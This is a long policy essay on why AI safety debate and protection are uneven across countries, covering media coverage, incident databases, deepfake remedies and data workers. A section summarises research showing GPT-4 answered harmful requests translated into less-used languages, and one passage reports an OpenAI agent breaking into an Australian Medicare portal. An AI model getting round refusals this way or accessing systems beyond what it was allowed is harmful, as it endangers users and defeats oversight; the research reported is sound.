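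Technology sections carried 36% of the articles and business sections 19%. "Google", "Microsoft" and "ChatGPT" were among the most common words, while "Africa" and "African" appeared rarely. Nkoala and colleagues argue that the coverage's emphasis on useful tools may encourage governments to adopt AI quickly without enough consultation or ethical oversight.

They also conclude that Western authors dominate the coverage, but their figures only partly support this. Western news organisations and journalists produced 26% of the articles, while African journalists, news organisations and content creators produced at least 29%. The researchers also limited the six countries with the most articles to 100 each. This gave smaller countries more weight, but South Africa and Nigeria had published 73% of the original set, so the percentages don't describe what a typical African reader sees.

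Wire stories can bring debate about severe risks to countries where few local reporters cover it. In March 2023 the Ghanaian site Yen ran an AFP story about critics of an open letter on AI that Elon Musk had signed. A reader in Accra could follow an argument about the most powerful models, but would not have learned whether Ghanaian police or lenders used AI, which would take a local reporter time to investigate.

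Press releases are a greater worry, because a company has little reason to announce its product's faults. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American newspapers, found that coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers. The problem therefore isn't confined to Africa, but it is worse where a newsroom can't spare anyone to call a second source.

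Some of the African articles warned of job losses, deepfakes and sexual extortion. allAfrica's *Hype and Western Values Are Shaping AI Reporting in Africa*, a summary by the same researchers, states that discussion of jobs and inequality was largely missing. In the full study, however, worries about AI appear often, though optimistic stories outnumber them.

### Excited and nervous publics

Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), found a similar regional division in public opinion, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In the United States, 64% of adults, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, think AI is developing too fast, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

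Public concern about AI matches the list of frontier AI laws fairly well, except that South Korea has one although it is in one of the regions more excited about AI. Concern matches broad AI bills less well, since Brazil and Chile have them and Canada, where people are nervous about AI, does not. The US Congress has also passed none of its frontier AI bills, despite agreement among voters of both parties.

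People can also be both excited and worried about AI. A farmer in Maharashtra may be keen on an app that identifies crop diseases and furious at someone who uses a cloned voice to trick her mother. In poorer countries, international online surveys tend to disproportionately reach urban and educated people, who may have more to gain from AI than most others in their country.

Many people may have no settled opinion about AI. In a nationally representative survey of 3,095 South Africans, which the Global Center on AI Governance helped design, about two-thirds had very little idea what "AI" meant. A politician who promised to control it would first have to explain the term. People can still object to the harm AI does without knowing the term. For example, a woman who finds a fake nude image of herself online will want it removed, whether or not she knows what software produced it.

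### Whether concern comes before debate

Public concern can push lawmakers to act, but policy debate can also cause public concern. Newspaper coverage and congressional testimony about AI both increased after ChatGPT's release. It is unclear from the timing whether the public, reporters or politicians influenced the others, because they were all responding to the same product. Fewer people in poorer countries had tried ChatGPT, which may help explain why there is less debate there.

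Public concern seems to be most effective when it is about something specific, such as South Korea's Telegram channels. Americans who think AI is moving too fast haven't told their representatives what speed they want or who should enforce it, so companies can argue for a weak law, or none, without directly opposing public opinion.

China does not fit this explanation well. Its regulators have issued binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, although independent campaigners and journalists work under severe restrictions. A government can act on AI for its own reasons, including control over information. Pressure from outside government probably matters more in democracies, and it may have more effect on whom rules protect than on whether they exist.

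### Whether funded advocacy imports priorities

Foreign money can also create a debate that few local people asked for. Suppose a Canadian foundation pays a group in Maravia to campaign on AI that escapes human control. The group holds conferences, newspapers report them and a senator introduces a bill. An index records growing attention to AI safety, but the pensioners still have no protection from voice cloning, and the campaign stops when the grant ends.

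Some of the evidence makes this worry reasonable. Foreign donors provide most of GIRAI's funding, and its indicators follow international commitments, so a government could improve its score with policies that its own citizens would rank well below electricity or clinics. If two-thirds of South Africans barely know the term "AI", a detailed national programme on AI safety can hardly be a response to popular demand.

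A group with foreign funding can still be raising a local concern. Brazilian groups oppose facial recognition because it discriminates against Black and Indigenous people in their own cities. In Kenya, the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state body, has named online violence against women and the weaponization of AI as key threats to peaceful elections in 2027, according to CIPESA's *Kenya’s 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and Media Rights*. The Global Center on AI Governance planned a free online course on responsible AI for 200 people and had to make room for over 1,000.

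Local groups can also use foreign-funded research for their own purposes. Media Rights Agenda reported that Nigeria ranked well on GIRAI, along with the researchers' warning that the country still had much to do. A Nigerian group without the money to compare 135 countries could therefore tell its government where it was falling short.

American and European advocacy groups also depend on donors, and their priorities don't always match the public's. Asking whether the people a campaign claims to help had any part in choosing its aims is a better check on imported priorities than looking at the donor's nationality. The African Hub's learning circles give women a say in those aims, if the researchers change their plans when the women say something else matters more.

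## The view that debate is widespread but goes by other names

On this view, many countries that seem quiet about AI safety are debating the same harms under other names, such as data protection, labour, language, elections, surveillance or sovereignty. Women in one of the African Hub's learning circles, for example, can describe threats and fabricated images without using the term "AI safety". Their legislators may not use it either, if they treat the problem as cybercrime or violence against women. If this view is right, part of the regional gap comes from the terms researchers search for.

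### A court case that a count would miss

The Brazilian consumer group IDEC's case against ViaQuatro, the São Paulo metro operator, shows how debate about AI safety can go by another name. The company had put up advertising screens with cameras and, without passengers' consent, used software to guess the emotions, age and sex of anyone who looked at the screens.

A count of AI laws would miss IDEC's case, because IDEC relied on consumer protection law, and Brazil's consumer code dates from 1990. A search of court records for "AI safety" would probably miss it too, since the dispute was about consent. A search for "artificial intelligence" would find it only if the lawyers or judges used that phrase instead of "biometric data" or "facial detection". Ordinary people are even less likely to use the phrase, since many barely know what "AI" means, as the Global Center on AI Governance's South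 African survey found.

Translation can also lead a search to overcount debate about AI safety. Portuguese and Spanish each use a single word, *segurança* and *seguridad*, for both safety and security. A search for *seguridad* and "artificial intelligence" would pick up the unit that Argentina's government created to use AI in security work, which civil society groups see as a possible danger.

A count can miss parliamentary debates in the same way. Suppose Maravia's next parliament treats voice cloning as a banking problem and passes a Telephone Fraud Act, which makes banks delay unusual transfers. Stanford HAI's software searches for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm", so it would probably miss the act and give Maravia a score of zero, even though the act would give pensioners some protection against an AI harm.

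### Older laws and regional declarations

Many African countries have laws that could apply to some AI harms. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) counts 36 of 54 countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybercrime or cybersecurity, and describes these laws as foundations for AI safety. However, researchers for GIRAI's first edition found activity on "safety, accuracy and reliability" in only 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed.

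Okolo and Raji (2026) write in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that about 38 African countries have data protection laws that cover automated processing. They consider these laws insufficient to regulate AI because the laws protect only personal data. A data protection authority could act against a lender that profiled borrowers illegally, but it might have no power over a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice.

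These laws are also weak evidence of debate. The EU's data protection law has served as a model for other countries, and a legislature that borrowed from it may have adopted a clause on automated decisions without discussing AI.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is better evidence. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how much risk they pose, whereas the African strategy groups risks largely by their source or by what they threaten. Okolo and Raji list four groups:

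- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' use of water
- system-level risks, such as bias and misuse of personal data
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

But the strategy does use the word "safety". Segun and colleagues point out that it calls for technical standards on the safety and security of AI systems and for a yearly conference on the subject. A search for "safety" would find the strategy but might miss most of the harms it covers.

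Latin American governments adopted the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics in October 2023, just over a week before the Bletchley summit. The declaration is based on human rights and, like the African strategy, emphasises indigenous knowledge. Chile hosted the Santiago meeting and then signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the same government can take part in both debates.

### Data colonialism

Some scholars think the word "safety" leaves out the main problem. They write about "data colonialism", which *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) describes as the extraction of data from the measurable traces of life. The paper draws on Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, as well as the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe and Paola Ricaurte, who works in Mexico. In this account, technology companies take records of what people say, buy and do, much as colonial powers took land, minerals and labour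 from their colonies and made most of the profit elsewhere.

*Decolonial AI* (2020) extends the idea from data to algorithms. It uses the term "algorithmic coloniality" to describe how algorithms affect who gets resources, how people behave and who suffers discrimination in different societies.

A foreign company might record Hausa speakers, pay Nigerians low wages to label the recordings, and sell the resulting transcription service to Nigerian hospitals. Even if the service worked perfectly and harmed no patient, a critic of data colonialism would object that Nigerians supplied the data and labour while foreigners own the product, which better testing would not change.

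Global Voices' *The AI divide* reports that the main question at a 2025 conference on AI in Africa was who benefits from the technology. It notes that Africa generates a great deal of data but has only 2% of the world's data centres. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026) similarly describes the Global South as a testing ground that supplies large technology companies with data, labour and natural resources.

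The comparison with colonialism has limits. Colonial rule depended on force, while many people choose to use an app and benefit from it. That choice is less free when they have no real alternative. *Decolonial AI* itself warns against sweeping historical narratives and against speaking for the oppressed.

Much of this debate is about ownership and power, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude from even the wide sense of AI safety. Mistreating data workers could count as a harm from AI, but a dispute over who profits from a data centre is harder to include. Treating every argument about digital sovereignty as an argument about safety would exaggerate how much governments are doing to prevent harm.

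### The case against a narrow definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject a definition at the other extreme, "the Catastrophic Conception", which treats AI safety as wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. People can adopt it without noticing. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, starts with harmful consequences in general but then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see no good reason for a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and others.

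*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, warns that linking safety too closely to existential risk could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt predictions of existential risk resist safety measures. The last danger matters most for legislation. A senator who thinks superintelligence is science fiction might vote against requiring tests of AI models, even though the tests could also catch a chatbot that encourages teenagers to harm themselves.

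A definition can also be too wide. If every law on fraud, privacy or work counts as AI safety policy, almost every country is active and comparing them is pointless. A workable compromise would be to count any debate in which people are responding to something an AI system did, whatever they call it. This would include the metro case and Maravia's fraud act but exclude a clause copied from European law without discussion.

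### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO's readiness assessments are some of the best evidence for this view. They began in December 2022, and by 2025 UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, according to the ITU. Stanford HAI found that most of the main AI producers have not taken part.

Bangladesh's report appeared in November 2025 (UNDP, *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, 2025). India's followed at the New Delhi summit, after consultations with more than 600 people and groups from government, universities, industry and civil society (Digital Watch, *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*, 2026). India has therefore had a substantial discussion of AI, even though Stanford HAI counts only one law there.

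The assessments help countries apply UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which has 11 policy areas, including data, gender, culture, labour and health. Safety is one of its principles, but none of the policy areas has the word in its title. A government could therefore discuss harm from AI at length in UNESCO's terms and produce very little that a search for "AI safety" would find.

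However, countries can take part without regulating AI. They apply the recommendation voluntarily (OECD, 2026). Cambodia went through the assessment without a finished national AI strategy and while still working on data protection and cybersecurity laws (OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026)). Chile's assessment produced advice, which a Chilean whose loan application was rejected by a bank's software could not rely on in court. According to indicelatam.cl, the advice included prioritising the same two kinds of law and creating a specialised body to oversee AI policy.

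The pattern of participation also can't show that Latin America discusses AI more than Western Europe does, because UNESCO designed the assessments for countries at an earlier stage of governing AI.

Some people in the participating regions think there is too little debate. In the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, a senior state attorney at the country's justice ministry argues that AI's ethical and political implications are largely absent from public discussion in many developing countries. The attorney's example is a credit system that refuses a West African family a loan for a funeral because it classifies the expense as irresponsible. This is one person's opinion, but it raises the possibility that some harms are not publicly debated under any name.

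### The reply about severe risks

People who worry mainly about severe risks can accept that many countries debate AI under other names and still think those countries are unprepared. An AI system that escaped human control, a pathogen designed with AI, or a large cyberattack could cross any border. To respond to a new pathogen, a government needs disease surveillance, laboratories and a quick way to get information from the developer of the model involved. Five years of debate about biased lending might give it officials who can audit loan records, but that skill, though valuable, would help little in an epidemic.

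Segun and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the risks from frontier models as universal, though unequal in their effects. They count loss of control and the theft of military AI by armed groups among Africa's concerns. One of their main proposals is an African AI safety institute with enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. They want to add Africa's concerns to the international agenda without dropping the severe risks already on it.

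The reply is less convincing for cyberattacks. Africa already has cybercrime laws and computer incident response teams. They might struggle with the number of attacks that AI makes possible, but they can help a bank recover whether a person or an AI agent broke into it.

### Whether the two agendas compete for attention

Some critics also argue that money, talent and attention go to unlikely catastrophes instead of to harms that marginalised people already suffer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls this the "Distraction Argument". Critics on the other side doubt that AI ethics researchers' recommendations are practical.

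*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Google searches and the funding of AI ethics organisations suggest that interest in present harms held steady or grew as talk of existential risk increased. In Stanford HAI's count of papers at six AI conferences, papers on fairness and bias also increased, from 408 in 2024 to 462 in 2025, while those on security and safety rose from 521 to 641. The share on fairness and bias fell slightly, from 28% to 26% of the total across the four topics counted.

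Topics compete for time at a two-day summit more than they do in a research field, which can grow. Bot Populi complains that by the Seoul summit of 2024 the safety debate "had shrunk" to malicious uses, such as chemical and biological weapons, and thresholds for severe risks. A ministry with two AI specialists faces the same problem every week. Topics are therefore most likely to compete for attention in small governments, but search trends and conference papers reveal very little about these governments. A single law can still address different concerns, as Brazil's bill would by covering both hiring software and models that pose systemic risk.

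### Institutions that both agendas could use

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly ignore each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from the two fields, using a language model to score most of them and checking a sample themselves. They classed 95.4% as not engaging substantially with the other field, and only 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the two. Yet researchers in both fields worry about unreliable benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, and weak governance.

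Governments also tend to treat the subjects separately. The UN's Global Dialogue had one theme for safe and trustworthy AI and another for human rights and accountability, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. Delegates at the same forum could therefore discuss either subject without the other.

Incident reporting should be fairly easy to share. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human and labour rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. So one database could include both a discriminatory hiring program and a power cut caused by AI. Stanford HAI notes that the OECD's monitor collects news reports in many languages, while the AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors, leans towards English-language media.

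News reports can't replace a legal duty on developers to report incidents, though. OpenAI had documented its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal four weeks before it told anyone in Australia, and no journalist could have reported the incident from public information. A shared database would need both reports from inside companies, which people concerned with severe risks need, and complaints from the public, which bring many everyday harms to light.

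Testing is harder to combine because checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires biologists and tight security, unlike auditing a lender's software.

Language is one area where the same people could do both jobs. Segun and colleagues propose benchmarks in at least 25 African languages as part of an early warning system for deepfakes and incitement. Evaluators who speak Hausa could also check whether a model that refuses an English request for help with a weapon refuses the same request in Hausa. Such joint work is still rare in research. None of the 59 papers that connected the two fields dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the papers that stayed within one field.

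## Whose harms are addressed

Uneven attention to AI safety matters most if it leaves people less protected, but attention and protection don't always go together. For a victim of AI to get help, somebody has to record the harm, a rule has to cover it, and the victim has to obtain a remedy, such as compensation, the removal of an image or the offender's conviction. A country can manage one of these steps and fail at the next. Police in Maravia recorded 4,000 cases of voice-cloning fraud, but no rule required banks or voice-cloning services to act on them. The EU banned nudification apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, but most of the popular ones were still online the day the ban took effect.

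### Where incident reports come from

Researchers and officials who want to know how AI harms people often start with public databases of incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. When the paper was written, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. Both rely mainly on news. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, where human editors check them. The OECD uses software to group stories about the same event and language models to decide which ones describe harm.

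Just 123 named volunteers had made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, or about 40 each. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the submitted articles are almost exclusively in English. One prolific contributor told the researchers about stopping work on an incident when new articles added nothing or time ran out. Some contributors use translation software, but if the database has no case from Nepal, the reason may be that no contributor reads Nepali newspapers.

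A third database, AIAAIC, records where incidents happened. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% were in the United States, 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. Some of the difference is probably real, because Americans were early users of many AI products, but these figures can't show how much.

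Research that uses the databases has the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used all three databases to analyse 1,331 incidents involving children, and cautions that its figures aren't global because the sources are mostly in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with what companies tell their investors, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A legislator in Dhaka who used either study to set priorities would be relying largely on harms to people in other countries.

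Mengesha and colleagues explain how small differences in reporting compound. A harm must be noticeable, somebody must recognise that AI caused it, and a record must survive. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. Suppose AI harms 1,000 people in each of two countries. If 80% of the remaining cases meet each of these six conditions in one country, about 262 reach the database. If 50% do in the other, about 16 reach it. The first country then appears to have more than 16 times as much harm.

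A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might give lower scores to people from certain postcodes. If no borrower can afford to sue the lender and no journalist writes about it, the lender may eventually replace the software without anyone noticing the pattern.

The OECD's method may also inflate the numbers for countries with a large English-language press. Its software processes news in four-day windows, so it can count a later article about the same event as a new incident. A fatal car crash that American newspapers cover for months might appear several times, while one in Dhaka that gets a single day of coverage would appear at most once.

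The databases miss most harm in rich countries too. Mengesha and colleagues used figures published by OpenAI to estimate how often chatbots encouraged American users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories from the OECD's monitor, it contained one individual American case for 2024 and three for 2025. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but even if it is ten times too high, the databases record almost none of this harm.

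Laws that require companies to report incidents won't fill the gap soon. In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found such laws only in the EU, California and New York, where the duty starts in 2027, and none requires officials to publish the reports. A government with few recorded incidents therefore shouldn't conclude that it has few problems.

### Which harms have rules

GIRAI shows how many of its 135 countries have a binding or non-binding framework on each type of harm. The table gives some of the figures that the Global Center on AI Governance published.

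| Subject of the framework | Countries | Share of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 55 | 41% |
| Children's rights | 55 | 41% |
| Misinformation and violence that AI makes easier | 49 | 36% |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 47 | 35% |
| Protection of workers | 39 | 29% |
| *For comparison:* retraining and new skills | 72 | 53% |
| *For comparison:* AI literacy | 71 | 53% |

Governments seem more willing to teach people about AI than to restrain those who use it against them. At least 33 countries have a framework on retraining workers but none on protecting them. This fits the view that many governments put development first, though training also costs less and upsets fewer employers.

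Many of the frameworks have had little effect so far. Of the 55 countries with a framework on children's rights, 27 showed signs of implementing it, as did 24 of the 55 with one on gender. So only about one country in five is visibly using an AI framework to protect children. Fifty-two governments support local-language technology, but few require developers to adapt their systems to local conditions.

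The announcement doesn't break these figures down by region, but most of the gaps are probably in the Global South, where countries have fewer frameworks overall. The figures also leave out older laws on fraud, obscenity or employment, which may help a victim more than a strategy with a chapter on children.

The researchers also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries, about a quarter of the total. Kenya, Ghana and Uganda are among the African countries with documented cases of what the index classes as unacceptable-risk AI. The 35 may not be the worst offenders, because a local researcher can find evidence more easily where courts and newspapers are free to expose the state. Victims may have to complain to the same government that put them under surveillance, and an AI law enforced by a ministry won't help them much unless the courts are independent.

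### A sexual deepfake in three countries

Suppose a man uploads a female colleague's holiday photo to a nudification website, then posts the realistic nude it produces on a large social network and on a small forum based abroad. The woman's options depend heavily on whether she lives in Graz in Austria, Cleveland in the United States or Lucknow in India.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned offering or using AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers general image generators and chatbots that lack adequate safeguards, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026). The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

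The ban probably doesn't cover the man himself, because the AI Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal use. In March 2026, Austrian lawmakers were still discussing a specific legal basis for prosecuting people like him, which an EU directive requires by June 2027. The teacher could still sue him under Austrian law on the use of a person's picture.

She could also complain about the website to the national authority that enforces the AI Act. But the Austrian government had not named one by the day the ban began, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). Germany had chosen its network regulator, which Koever reports received more than 40 new positions for its AI work. The Commission notes that people can also enforce the ban directly in court, but that is of little use if nobody knows who owns the website.

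To have the picture removed, she must report it to the social network and the forum separately. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU law obliges both to deal with such reports but sets no fixed deadline. Data protection law also gives her a right to have the image erased, but she must request this separately for each web address.

In Cleveland, the teacher can use a federal law, the Take It Down Act, which created new crimes and new duties for platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service. The man could go to prison for up to two years for publishing the image. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had 48 hours to remove a reported image and any identical copies they know of, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the social network does nothing in that time, the teacher can report it to the Federal Trade Commission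 (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, as the FTC explains in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

She can't sue the social network under the Act, so she depends on the commission to act against it. The commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites when the duty began, but it would have trouble compelling a forum abroad to comply. The Act also doesn't ban the nudification website. Minnesota has tried to ban such tools, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Techdirt, a technology blog that is itself critical of the tools, considers the law so broad that it violates the constitutional right to free speech.

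In Lucknow, the deadline is much shorter. India's February 2026 rules on synthetic media give a platform two hours from a victim's complaint to take down a nude or sexual image of her, including a fake one. A platform that ignores her can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts, and she can appeal to a government committee. The rules also require online services with AI image tools to prevent people from making such images. Publishing obscene or sexually explicit material online, real or fake, was already a crime in India, punishable by up to three or five years in prison for a first offence.

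| | Austria | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to remove a reported image | None fixed | 48 hours | 2 hours |
| Rule on the tool | EU ban since December 2026 | No federal ban | Online services must prevent such images |
| Criminal law on publishing the image | No specific offence as of March 2026 | Up to 2 years in prison | Up to 3 or 5 years, under obscenity law |
| Where to complain about a platform | Communications regulator or courts | Federal Trade Commission | Government appeals committee |

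India therefore has the strictest removal rule of the three, although Stanford HAI's count of AI legislation includes only one Indian law. But staff with two hours to judge a complaint may remove lawful pictures to be safe. The rule also can do little about the forum abroad, a problem all three countries share.

Indian police have also caught an offender without relying on an AI statute. In November 2023 a video spread with the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face in place of another woman's. Delhi police opened a case under existing laws on forgery, identity theft and privacy, and arrested a man in southern India about ten weeks later. But Mandanna is a film star, and the case was national news. A teacher in Lucknow would probably find it much harder to interest the police, particularly if officers blamed her for the picture.

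### How well the European and American rules work

The EU's ban had little visible effect at first. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The investigators also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist, to avoid harming anyone. None of the sites refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be a box users ticked to confirm they had consent.

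NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that only one leading site, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. Ireland, where several of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

One day is too short to judge a law, and the Commission has started to press the companies that lead people to the sites, asking Apple, Google and Meta what they do to keep nudification tools off their services. Mantzarlis found that the sites depend on mainstream companies such as Google and Cloudflare to operate, so this approach may work better than pursuing the sites one by one. But at least two of the sites sent photos to what they labelled as Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, so new sites can replace the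 ones that close.

The ban could also protect people outside Europe. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, and only 6.3 million came from the EU. A site's potential victims in India would benefit if regulators forced it to close, but not if it merely blocked European visitors, as the weaker versions of the Brussels effect would suggest.

Shultz and colleagues show that even powerful women in Europe have trouble getting rid of deepfakes. In late September 2026 they searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, whom they describe as one in six of the women in the Parliament.

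That figure covers members "depicted in or associated with" such material, so it is higher than the number who appeared in images. Eight women, or about 3% of the female members, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were online at the time. For another 22 members, a page placed a link to a nudification tool beside their portrait or biography. In many other cases, a search result remained but the page was empty or gone. These results still do harm because anyone who looks up the politician can see them. For ten members, Google returned results from a site that authorities had seized nearly four months earlier.

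Shultz and colleagues attribute the failure partly to rules that apply only after the harm and rely on victims to find the images. The EU's strictest duties also apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the images are on small sites, often outside Europe. These women have staff, lawyers and access to the people who write EU law. If they can't get the images removed, the teacher in Graz has little chance of getting the foreign forum to act.

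Sexual images of children were illegal in the United States long before the Take It Down Act, and Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people accused of using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make them. X, the social network where many people used Grok, had reported some of the suspects. Other victims are suing xAI, and their cases may establish whether a company is liable for what its image generator produces. The Act does not cover that question, so courts will have to decide it under older law.

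These cases weaken the idea that heavy attention reliably protects people. The EU and the United States have debated sexual deepfakes for years, and victims in both places can still fail to get an image removed. But the debate has changed what victims can demand. The teacher in Cleveland can now hold the social network to a federal deadline, which she could not have done two years ago.

### AI fakes in South Asian elections

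Election fakes are harder to remedy than intimate ones because the harm may be complete within hours. On the day of Bangladesh's general election in January 2024, a fake video circulated on Facebook in which Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate, seemed to withdraw from the race. Removing the video the next morning would have been too late for anyone who had stayed at home because of it. Nigar won anyway, but the video could have decided a closer contest.

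Such fakes may be less common than the publicity suggests. In 2023, the political scientists Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard asked several hundred WhatsApp users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh to share data from their groups. Among 1,858 messages that people had forwarded many times, fewer than two dozen, or about 1%, contained AI-generated material. The study ended before the 2024 general election, and image generators were much weaker then than they are now. It is good evidence that most rumours in Indian politics were made without AI at the time, but not that they still are.

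Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) similarly found AI-related election misinformation in more than a dozen countries in 2024 but no clear measure of its effect. A small average effect can hide serious harm to individuals. For instance, female candidates may leave politics because of sexual deepfakes, which a study of votes would not detect.

India acted on election deepfakes without a new law. In May 2024 its Election Commission told political parties to remove deepfakes from their accounts within three hours of learning about them. The order applied to parties, so it did little about anonymous accounts or private WhatsApp groups, where much of the material spreads.

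Stricter rules are also risky, as they are in Kenya. While former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison before Pakistan's February 2024 election, his party used an AI clone of his voice, with his approval, to deliver his speeches. A broad ban on AI voices in campaigns would have blocked those speeches but not videos edited without AI. A government could also enforce such a ban mainly against its opponents.

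Platforms have put much less effort into elections outside the United States. According to internal documents that *The New York Times* reported in 2021, Facebook planned to spend 87% of its time for classifying misinformation on the United States, where about a tenth of its daily users lived. The figure is old, and the company said it left out outside fact-checkers. But it shows why a removal deadline may achieve less for posts in Bengali than for posts in English, since a person or software has to interpret a post before the platform can decide whether to remove it.

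### Model safety in less-used languages

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but early research found that this training worked much less well outside English. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, 520 harmful requests in English and 12 other languages. The model complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. It complied with 79% in at least one of four less-used languages, and with 11% in at least one of four widely spoken languages other than English.

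The 79% is higher than the rate for any one language, because a request counted if it got a harmful answer in at least one language in the group. The highest rate for one language was 53%. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and developers have known about the weakness since the study appeared.

People who speak these languages can also receive harmful answers without looking for them. In another 2023 study, Yue Deng and colleagues compared ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers in languages with a lot of text online and languages with very little. When users weren't trying to get around the safeguards, harmful answers were about three times as common in the languages with little text. For instance, a farmer who asks about pesticides in such a language may get worse advice than one who asks in English.

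More recent evidence shows that a model can pass a test in one language and fail it in another, even when both are widely spoken. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on emergency calls in English and Mandarin, varying details about the people involved. Overall bias was nearly the same in both languages, but gender bias was about twice as large in Mandarin and racial bias about twice as large in English. A police force in an English-speaking city that relied on tests in Mandarin would miss about half of the racial bias. The study doesn't cover less-used languages, but it gives a good reason to test in each one rather than assume that English results carry over.

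Here limited attention probably does leave people less protected. Nepali speakers can't fix the model, and Nepal's government has little leverage over its developer and isn't represented in the network of institutes that could ask for tests in Nepali. But local universities could do some of the work cheaply, since anyone with access to a model can ask it questions and publish the answers. A hospital in Kathmandu would then at least know whether the product it is about to buy is safe for its patients.

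### Data workers in Kenya

Some of the people who make AI safer for others are harmed by the work. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Nairobi had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for harmful text. The workers were employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, and took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour.

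Sama also employed moderators in Nairobi to review Facebook posts for Meta. One of them, Daniel Motaung, sued both companies in May 2022, alleging that they had exploited the moderators and that he had lost his job for trying to organise a union. In 2023, after Sama ended its work for Facebook, more than 180 other moderators sued, alleging that their dismissal was unlawful and that another contractor had refused to hire them. The companies dispute the claims.

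Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at a large Nairobi hospital, assessed 144 of the moderators for their case and diagnosed 81% of them with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, according to court documents that CNN reported in December 2024. All 144 were suing, and there was no comparison group, so the figure can't be applied to moderators in general. Still, a rate that high would be hard to explain unless the work played a large part.

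The workers in both lawsuits rely on Kenya's constitution and employment law rather than an AI law, and they sued in the country's ordinary labour court. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it has no office in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and let both cases proceed. So Kenya has more leverage over a foreign company than the simplest version of that argument implies, at least when the harm occurs in Nairobi.

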